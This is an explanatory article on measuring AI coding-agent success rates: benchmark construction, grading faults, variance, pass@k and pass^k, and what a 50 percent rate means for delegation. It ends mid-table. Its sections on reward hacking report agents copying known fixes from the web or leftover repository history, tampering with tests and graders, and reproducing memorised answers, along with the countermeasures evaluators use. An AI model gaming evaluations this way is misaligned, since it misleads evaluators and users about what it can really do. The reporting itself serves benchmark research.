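# How success rates on AI coding tasks are measured, and what a 50 percent success rate means for delegating work

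## What does it mean for an AI agent to succeed at a coding task?

An AI coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer. It reads files, runs commands and edits code, receives the results, and continues until it has something to submit. Researchers and AI companies compare agents by their success rate, which is roughly the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that an agent completes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses these results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent's predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

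Both figures come from many individual attempts, each of which a program or a person has marked as a success or a failure.

### One task from start to finish

A user of Requests, a popular Python library for fetching data over the web, reported a bug. Every web request names a method, most often GET, and the user's program supplied that word as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. A line in the library converted the bytes to text but kept the b and the quotation marks as part of the method name, so the server returned a "not found" error.

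*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this report and 2,293 others like it into test tasks. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of an agent's attempt at this one. The agent's instructions were the user's report followed by general advice, such as to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it. The agent worked in a container, a sealed-off system with its own files and programs, which held the library's code as it stood before the maintainers repaired it. The agent received neither that repair nor the tests that came with it.

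At each step the model wrote a few sentences about its plan and then one command. Software around the model ran the command and returned the output. The agent searched for the file named in the report, found two copies, and opened the one outside the build folder. The file had 671 lines and the viewer displayed only 100 at a time, so the agent searched the file for the faulty function and jumped to line 428. There it added code to decode the method to text if it arrived as bytes. It then wrote a short script that sent a request with a method in bytes to a test address, ran the script, and got back the code for success. It deleted the script and submitted its changes. The whole attempt took ten commands. The agent had ignored the advice to reproduce the bug first, and because it ran its script only after the edit, the result could not show that the edit had caused the request to succeed.

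The grader was a program that applied the agent's changes to the library and ran the project's own tests, without depending on that script. In every SWE-bench task, at least one test fails on the old code and passes with the maintainers' fix. Other tests, typically about fifty, check that nothing else has broken. The agent's version passed, so the attempt counted as a success.

Yang and colleagues noticed that the maintainers had fixed the bug by calling a conversion function already in the library, whereas the agent had written the conversion out again. Duplication of this kind can make a project harder to maintain, but the tests can't detect it, so it doesn't lower the agent's benchmark score.

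The *model* in this episode was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A language model by itself only produces text. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of commands and results. Here, the scaffold was SWE-agent. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that scoring an agent means scoring both together. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a *task suite* is the fixed collection the tasks come from.

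The *grader* is the program or person that decides whether a run succeeded. For coding tasks, it usually judges the state in which the agent leaves the computer, regardless of what the agent reports about its work. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says it has reserved a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

Other suites have a similar structure. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, has a written instruction, a container, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

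### Calculating a success rate

The *success rate* is the share of runs that the grader accepts, averaged over the suite's tasks. Suppose a suite has five tasks and an agent attempts each of them four times.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
| C | fail | pass | fail | pass | 50% |
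| D | fail | fail | pass | fail | 25% |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |

The success rate is (100 + 75 + 50 + 25 + 0) / 5 = 50 percent. Pooling all the runs gives the same rate, 10 accepted out of 20, because every task had four runs. If a machine fault had erased two of the runs of task E, the pooled rate would be 10 out of 18, or 56 percent, while the average over tasks would still be 50 percent.

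Evaluators can also weight the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) grouped METR's tasks into families of similar problems and weighted each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that many variants of one problem would not dominate the result. If D and E were two variants of the same problem, each would have a weight of 0.71 and the agent would score 55 percent.

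A single pass through the suite can mislead. In the table's columns, the same agent scores 40, 60, 40 and 60 percent. Larger suites are steadier. When Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on 300 tasks, its score stayed between 17.3 and 18.7 percent. But scores on large suites still vary. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench. They found that a score based on one run per task could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a reported gain of two or three points may only reflect which runs were picked. Evaluators therefore repeat their runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies three.

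### What the figure depends on

Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck, but the success rate still depends on decisions the evaluator made beforehand, and four of those can change it a lot.

An agent's success rate depends most obviously on the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested OpenAI's model o1 on three suites. It scored 100 percent on single-step questions that take a person a few seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. It scored 54 percent on HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours, and 7 percent on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. Scores on one suite can be a poor guide to scores on another, even when the two look alike. *TerminalWorld* (2026), whose tasks come from recordings of people's command-line sessions, reports a correlation of only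 0.20 between agents' scores on its tasks and on Terminal-Bench.

Suites also change while keeping their names. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench omits saturated tasks from earlier versions, meaning tasks so easy for current agents that the results no longer distinguish one agent from another. Dropping task A from the toy suite for the same reason would lower the score from 50 to 37.5 percent, with no change in the agent. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimates for existing models shifted, which it attributed mainly to the changed tasks and random noise.

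Success also depends on the grader. A reviewer who insisted on the existing conversion function would have rejected the repair to Requests. Artificial Analysis combines different standards within one index. One suite uses pass or fail, while another gives zero if a blocking check fails and otherwise a mark between 70 and 100 percent. Graders and instructions can also be faulty, so an agent may fail a task it has essentially completed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired the tasks, scores among the 19 agents they tested rose by up to 12 points.

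The effect of the scaffold is clearest in experiments that keep the model fixed. On the full SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31 percent of the issues when it was given a selection of files and had to write its fix in one attempt. The same model resolved 12.47 percent when it ran inside SWE-agent. On a subset of 300 tasks, Yang and colleagues compared SWE-agent with an agent that had only an ordinary command line. SWE-agent resolved 18 percent and the simpler agent resolved 11 percent. Without its special editing command, SWE-agent resolved 10.3 percent.

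Evidence from 2026 suggests that scaffolds have smaller effects, at least for work at the command line. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report difficulties, after which a script prompted it to continue. Average scores rose on two game benchmarks, by as much as 7.3 points on one, but the changes on Terminal-Bench were small and went in both directions. *TerminalWorld* also reports that scaffolds mainly affected cost. Changing one instruction is a much milder intervention than providing a new set of tools, so these results do not show that scaffolds have stopped mattering. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes Terminal-Bench results, still lists them by model and scaffold because the scaffold can affect scores.

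Evaluators also give every run a budget, which limits the agent's time, money or tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Yang and colleagues stopped each run at $4 and submitted whatever edits the agent had made by then. On the full benchmark, 630 of GPT-4 Turbo's runs ended this way, and 20 of those succeeded. Of the 1,589 runs that the agent submitted itself, 266 succeeded. This gap does not prove that more money would have helped, because harder tasks are more likely to exhaust the budget. Kwa and colleagues looked at the question more directly and found that all the models they studied did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the limit.

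An agent's success also depends on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources. The top entries on a leaderboard are often closer together than that. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory, using generous trial settings to find levels at which the limits no longer affect the scores.

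### From short functions to timed work

Grading code by running it became standard for language models only recently. Researchers had mostly compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution, which penalises a correct program for being written differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) instead used unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. Its benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 short functions to write from a description, with an average of 7.7 tests each. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, but its chance of success varied widely between problems. In three examples from the paper, the chance that a single attempt would pass was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in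 even positions, and 0.005 for reversing a simple scrambling of letters.

Tests that ask for functions of a few lines leave out most of what programmers do, such as finding the right place in a large body of code. Jimenez and colleagues therefore took their tasks from issues in 12 real Python projects, which averaged 438,000 lines of code. The best model they tested in 2023 resolved 1.96 percent of the issues. Scores on SWE-bench Verified later rose from 40 to over 80 percent in a single year, according to Anthropic. Once agents solve nearly all of a benchmark, it cannot measure much further progress, and percentages on different benchmarks have no common scale. In 2025, METR responded by timing people on the same tasks as agents. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, lasting from seconds to many hours, and used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to express an agent's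 results in human working time. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

### Three questions, one percentage

People who quote a success rate may want to know which of two models is better, how hard a task an agent can do, or whether to give it a particular job, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

Success rates are best suited to comparing models on the same tasks with the same grader, scaffold and budget, because errors that affect all the models alike tend to cancel out. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, the scores rose but the ranking of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.958). The ranking is still specific to that benchmark, as the weak agreement between Terminal-Bench and *TerminalWorld* shows, and a two-point lead may disappear in a second set of runs.

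Knowing how hard a task an agent can do requires a measure of difficulty as well as a success rate. An agent could score 50 percent on five-minute chores or on week-long projects. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human. Kwa and colleagues found that average success across models fell steadily as that time increased, though tasks of equal length still differed a great deal in difficulty.

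Whether to delegate a job to an agent depends partly on things no benchmark measures, such as how long the result takes to check and how much harm an unnoticed mistake could do. It also depends on how closely the job resembles the benchmark's tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than somebody who already knows the project. Even within a suite, the average success rate may be far from the rate on most individual tasks. In the toy example, the agent's average was 50 percent, but a person whose job resembled task A could expect it to succeed nearly every time, and a person whose job resembled task E could expect it to fail.

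## How are coding benchmarks built and graded, and where do the grades go wrong?

Most coding benchmarks reuse work that programmers have already finished. A repaired bug leaves behind a description of the problem, the faulty code, a working repair and often some tests. Researchers can assemble these into a graded task without writing any of them, so they can produce thousands of tasks with little effort. Many of the known grading errors arise because nobody wrote this material as an exam.

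### How SWE-bench makes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in *issues*. Programmers propose changes in *pull requests*, which the maintainers may merge into the project. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and put them through two filters.

The first filter kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written tests for the repair. The second filter ran those tests on each candidate. A program took the code as it stood before the pull request, added only the new tests, and recorded which passed. It then added the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. The filter kept a candidate if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors.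 About one in forty candidates remained, for a total of 2,294 tasks.

As in the Requests example, the agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, but not the tests or the contributor's repair, known as the reference fix. Its submission must pass the tests that failed before the reference fix and passed after it, as well as the tests that passed both before and after. An agent that repairs the bug but breaks one old feature therefore scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

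This procedure needs very little human labour, and no step in it checks that the issue contains enough information to pass the tests. Contributors write tests to check their own change, often after a discussion that the agent can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and an agent that made it work instead would fail, because their test checks for the exact wording of a warning, including the version in which the setting will disappear.

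### Verified and Pro

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers and the benchmark's creators. Three developers independently gave each of 1,699 tasks two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the description left out too much and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or higher on either. The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1 percent for their tests, and the screening removed 68.3 percent in all. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

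OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on Verified with the best scaffold, up from 16 percent on the original benchmark. Verified has an easier mix of tasks, since the developers estimated 196 of them would take less than 15 minutes. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which is what OpenAI expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

A year later, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and less exposed to memorisation. By their count, 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro leaves out small edits, and its reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and are split into three sets. Most published scores refer to the 731 public tasks. Scale AI keeps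 another 858 private to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. The last 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from startups.

The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the projects, but this legal deterrent works only if the companies respect it.

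People also rewrote each description and added a list of requirements, with the names of any functions that the tests call. These additions make the tests fairer, but they change what the benchmark measures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to carry out a detailed specification and largely avoids the harder job of working out what a vague report calls for.

### OpenAI's two audits

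Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 59.4 percent of the tasks, the tests or the description had faults serious enough to make success extremely difficult or impossible.

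That percentage applies to tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no agent could pass any of the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so it would have missed any tests there that were too easy to pass.

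OpenAI also checked whether models had memorised the answers. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. Another model judged how much information about the task their answers contained beyond what GPT-5 had supplied. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini did this from the identifier alone, including the line numbers of the change. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

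It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* appeared between mid-June and 9 July 2026, the date of a commentary on it by Hyrax (2026). The best score on Pro's public tasks had gone from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts at all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

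- Investigator agents examined each project's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. They did this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and formed their own opinion before they consulted the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

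OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true share could be higher.

An independent critic had warned of this in February. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random Pro tasks. Its most common finding was that the tests checked too little. This was a smaller problem in OpenAI's audit, where the agents found it in 4.1 percent of tasks and the engineers in 9.4 percent. The difference may come from how the two audits selected tasks. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which help identify tests that are too strict but are little help in finding ones that are too lenient.

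A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited all of Pro, estimated that 15 to 24 percent of its tasks are unsolvable. The commenter had raised the problem in the benchmark's repository but got no reply. Scale AI does not appear to have publicly answered OpenAI's audit either.

### Which way the faults push a score

*Overly strict tests* lower scores. In one Verified task, users of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wanted its diagrams to include type information. The contributor's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, although the issue never mentions it. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start.

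*Underspecified prompts* lower scores too. A pull request to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three separate bugs in one function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed only the described bug and failed. A description can also be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a Pro task whose description called for one space when the hidden test required two.

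*Tests that check too little* raise scores. In a Pro task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent had to let invited people register without an email address. Both tests supply an email address, so an agent could leave out the main feature and still pass.

*Contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, also raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. Contamination helps most where the tests are unfair, because an agent that can't deduce an arbitrary name may still have seen it in training.

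The size of the contamination effect is uncertain. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, but did not say how many points this added to their scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for the effect by comparing tasks from before that year with newer ones. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87 percent of the older tasks and 4.23 percent of the newer ones. With scores that low, even substantial contamination would have been hard to detect.

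A grader's errors can distort scores even when they run in opposite directions. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited Pro's grader and found that it accepted 8.5 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 24 percent of correct ones, according to Machine Herald (2026). Suppose these rates held for every agent. An agent that truly solved 10 percent of the tasks would then score about 15 percent, because most of its solutions would be wrong and the grader would accept some of them. An agent that truly solved half would score about 42 percent, and one that solved everything would score 76 percent. The grader would therefore overstate the success rates of weak agents and understate those of strong ones, making progress look slower than it was.

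Yet the best score on Pro was 80.3 percent, higher than a perfect agent should get on this calculation. OpenAI's figures raise the same problem. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 percent are sound, so an agent that scores 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7 percent of the set. By the engineers' count, that minimum is 14 percent. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes. In other cases, agents may have remembered the answers or looked them up.

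### Passing without solving the task

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the AI code editor company Cursor, measured how often this happens. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro without being told which had passed. In 63 percent of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out, usually from the public web and sometimes from a copy of the project's later history that the benchmark's builders had left in the container.

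Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 had earned about 55 of its original 87 points on tasks where it retrieved the fix, but it lost only 14, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Retrieving fixes may have added fewer than 14 points, because the restrictions also blocked ordinary documentation.

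Some agents go further and tamper with the grading, for instance by changing the tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, reports that agents tried to exploit the grader or the environment in 13.8 percent of runs. Agents solved fewer than 30 percent of its tasks.

Evaluators try to close these routes before a run and to catch exploits afterwards. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed later project history from their containers. Terminal-Bench 4.1's graders now run the agent's code in a separate process with restricted permissions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a model read the full record of every run that passes Terminal-Bench. The run scores zero if the agent altered the tests, copied the reference solution or obtained the expected answer from outside. Agents may install software and read documentation. They may even search for the solution,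 as long as they find nothing and then do the work themselves.

Artificial Analysis has its own version of FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to open-source projects. It uses fixed rules to reject clear exploits and a model to review the logs of doubtful cases, though the model can make mistakes. The firm counts only exploits that would otherwise have earned a pass, so its rates are not comparable with the 13.8 percent in *SWE-Marathon*.

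### Scaffold and budget

The scaffold can matter even more than the SWE-agent results suggested. OpenAI reports that on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent with an early scaffold that picked out files for it and 28.3 percent with a later one called CodeR.

Evaluators handle differences between scaffolds in two ways. Artificial Analysis often tests a model in its developer's own scaffold, so OpenAI's models run in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. This is close to what customers use, but it compares whole products rather than models alone. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model on Pro in the same scaffold, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. That makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, although a common scaffold may suit some models better than others.

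Customers now choose much of the budget, because developers sell models with several effort settings, and higher settings let the model use more tokens. Cursor publishes scores and costs for CursorBench 4.1, whose tasks come from real sessions in its editor.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 63.7% | $6.54 |
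| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58.8% | $17.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |

Gemini's score rises six points when its cost roughly doubles from the medium setting, and less than two points with the next increase. Fable's last 2.5 points cost an extra $30 per task. Headline scores usually come from the highest-cost settings, so a customer who chooses a cheaper one should expect worse results.

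Models can also use extra effort to look up the answer. Jain ran Opus 4.8 at several effort settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark that covers other programming languages. From the lowest setting to the highest, its score rose by 11.7 points with normal access and by 7.7 points with the repository history and the internet blocked. Blocking access therefore removed about a third of the apparent benefit of more effort.

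Different settings may account for part of the steep rise in Pro scores. OpenAI's figures start at 23.3 percent, but Deng and colleagues' main results put Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 43.6 percent. They also did separate runs with a limit of $2 per task, and OpenAI's lower starting point may reflect a similar limit. If so, the models improved by less than the 57-point rise suggests.

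### What developers report in late 2026

OpenAI named no successor to Pro, and developers have moved to several newer benchmarks. In June 2026, Anthropic was still reporting scores on Pro alongside FrontierCode, which grades whether a maintainer would merge the change. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on Pro and 29.3 percent on FrontierCode. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. Meta reported a DeepSWE score for Muse Spark 1.3 the same week. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, collected the figures.

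| Benchmark | Tasks | Leading scores | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line tasks | GPT-6 Astra 57.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8%, Claude Opus 5 52.3% | September 2026 | Vellum |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 long software tasks | Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% | September 2026 | Vellum |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | Changes to open-source projects | GPT-6 Astra 64.5% | September 2026 | Vellum |
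| CursorBench 4.1 | Ambiguous tasks across several files | Gemini 4 Neon 65.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 61.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 58.1% | Late 2026 | Cursor |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since September, so the first three rows understate what their best agents can do now.

Grading differs from row to row. Terminal-Bench runs tests and gives a pass or a fail. DeepSWE also checks the submitted code automatically, and in Datacurve's own audit, its grader accepted 0.3 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1 percent of correct ones. FrontierCode 2.0, the current version, combines tests with written criteria that a model applies, and gives a score instead of a pass or fail.

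Several models scored about 74 percent on DeepSWE's public leaderboard, with overlapping margins of error. OpenAI's launch chart used a result of 67.4 percent for Fable 5.1. Vellum notes that this made Astra's lead look larger than it did in other results.

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 first in September with 70 points and Astra at 67. Since November, the index has averaged scores on FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of 124 questions about how existing code works. A model checks each answer to these questions against a list of criteria, and the answer must meet all of them.

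The index has had eight versions since May 2026, and scores from different versions are not comparable. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro, one of the original components, with DeepSWE in June, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Fable 5 led the revised index with 77 points. By early September, its score was about 67, after Artificial Analysis had tightened the grading of the questions and begun giving zero for passes obtained through exploits.

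## Does a 50 percent success rate mean half the tasks or half the attempts?

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. A predictable agent always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the other 50. A coin-flip agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each task. Both score about 50 percent, so you can't tell them apart after one pass through the tasks. After four passes, the predictable agent has solved the same 50 tasks every time. The coin-flip agent has solved about 94 tasks at least once, but only about 6 of them every time.

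METR says the answer for its own tasks is "somewhere in between". For example, it found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5 succeeded in all of METR's usual six runs or failed in all six on two thirds of the tasks. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, that would have happened on only about 3 percent of them. Still, six successes don't establish that an agent always succeeds. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task has a 53 percent chance of succeeding six times in a row, so GPT-5 would probably sometimes fail some of the tasks it passed six times. Some of the tasks it failed six times may be broken. Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it in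 all of 100 runs, but six failures are much weaker evidence.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Evaluators describe this variation with two measures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p, and with runs that don't influence one another:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

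A suite's score is the average over its tasks. Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to evaluate generated programs, and Chen and colleagues adopted it for HumanEval. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service agents, which companies need to handle the same request well every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. If every task had had the same 61 percent chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

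An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed share of successes straight into the formula for pass@k gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues avoided this by making more runs than they needed, 200 per problem, and asking how often a random selection of k of them would contain a success. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. If c of n runs succeeded, there are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The unbiased estimates are then:

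pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the toy suite, the five tasks have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes in four runs each. For k = 2, each task's four runs form six pairs. On the task with two successes, one pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 5/6. On the task with one success, three pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1/2. Across all five tasks, pass@2 averages 67 percent and pass^2 averages 33 percent. Applying the simple formulas to the suite's overall success rate of 50 percent would give 75 and 25 percent, because that treats every task as equally hard.

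### What a second attempt is worth

Suppose METR's thirds describe 300 tasks, with 100 reliable ones that the agent always solves, 100 hopeless ones that it never solves, and 100 mixed ones, each of which it solves half the time. Its success rate is 50 percent, the same as a coin-flip agent's, but its results are unpredictable on only 100 of the tasks.

| | Coin-flip agent | Agent with METR's thirds |
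|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 94% | 65% |
| Four successes in four (pass^4) | 6% | 35% |
| Success on a second attempt, after one failure | 50% | 17% |
| Success on a third attempt, after two failures | 50% | 10% |

The 17 percent is the share of failed tasks that a second attempt solves. The agent fails 150 tasks on its first attempt, of which 100 are hopeless and 50 are mixed. A second attempt solves half of the mixed ones, or 25 of the 150. A third attempt does worse still, because 100 of the 125 remaining tasks are hopeless. The agent can't solve more than 67 percent of all the tasks, however many attempts it gets. Anthropic's guide to evaluations describes pass@k approaching 100 percent and pass^k falling to 0 by about ten runs. That is right for a task with a middling success rate, but not for a suite that contains reliable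 and hopeless tasks.

The assumption about the mixed tasks gives a high estimate of how often retries succeed. If success rates on those tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a second attempt after a failure would succeed only 11 percent of the time.

These figures apply to running the same agent again from the start with the same instructions. The odds may improve if a person reads the failed attempt and supplies a missing fact, or if a different agent tries the task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks written by practising engineers. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had similar average scores but often did well on different tasks. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks.

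Retries also help only if someone can recognise the attempt that worked, which pass@k assumes is always possible. One version of OpenAI's Codex solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval's problems with one attempt and 77.5 percent when Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick the best of 100 attempts. When they instead picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5 percent. A person without good tests may get little from the extra attempts and still has to check them.

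Knowing which kind of task one has is more useful than knowing the average success rate or retrying failed tasks. A person who gives the thirds agent all 300 tasks gets 150 successes and 150 failures, while someone who can pick out the reliable tasks and delegates only those gets 100 successes and no failures. Allowing up to four attempts at each task would take about 690 runs, 400 of them on tasks the agent can't do.

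The agent might be able to do some of this sorting itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. They distinguish calibration (whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate) from discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures). An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for sorting successes from failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of general research and reasoning tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Neither benchmark tests software engineering, so coding agents may differ, but the mixed results are a reason not to rely on an agent's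 confidence in its work.

In METR's data, results on tasks from the same family tend to be correlated. A few successes on one kind of job are therefore better evidence about the next job of that kind than a benchmark's average is.

### How consistent are current agents?

METR's example covers one model and a narrow range of task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzes METR's data for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83 percent of the pairings of model and task, the model either succeeded on every run or failed on every run. The expected figure would be about 60 percent if success depended only on the model, how long the task takes a human, and chance. An agent therefore tends to succeed repeatedly on one task and fail repeatedly on another of the same length.

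Two 2026 studies of coding agents allow a similar check. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and Vrdoljak and colleagues ran theirs five times on their own benchmark. The figures in brackets are what each agent would have scored if it had been equally likely to succeed at every task.

| Agent's model | Benchmark | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
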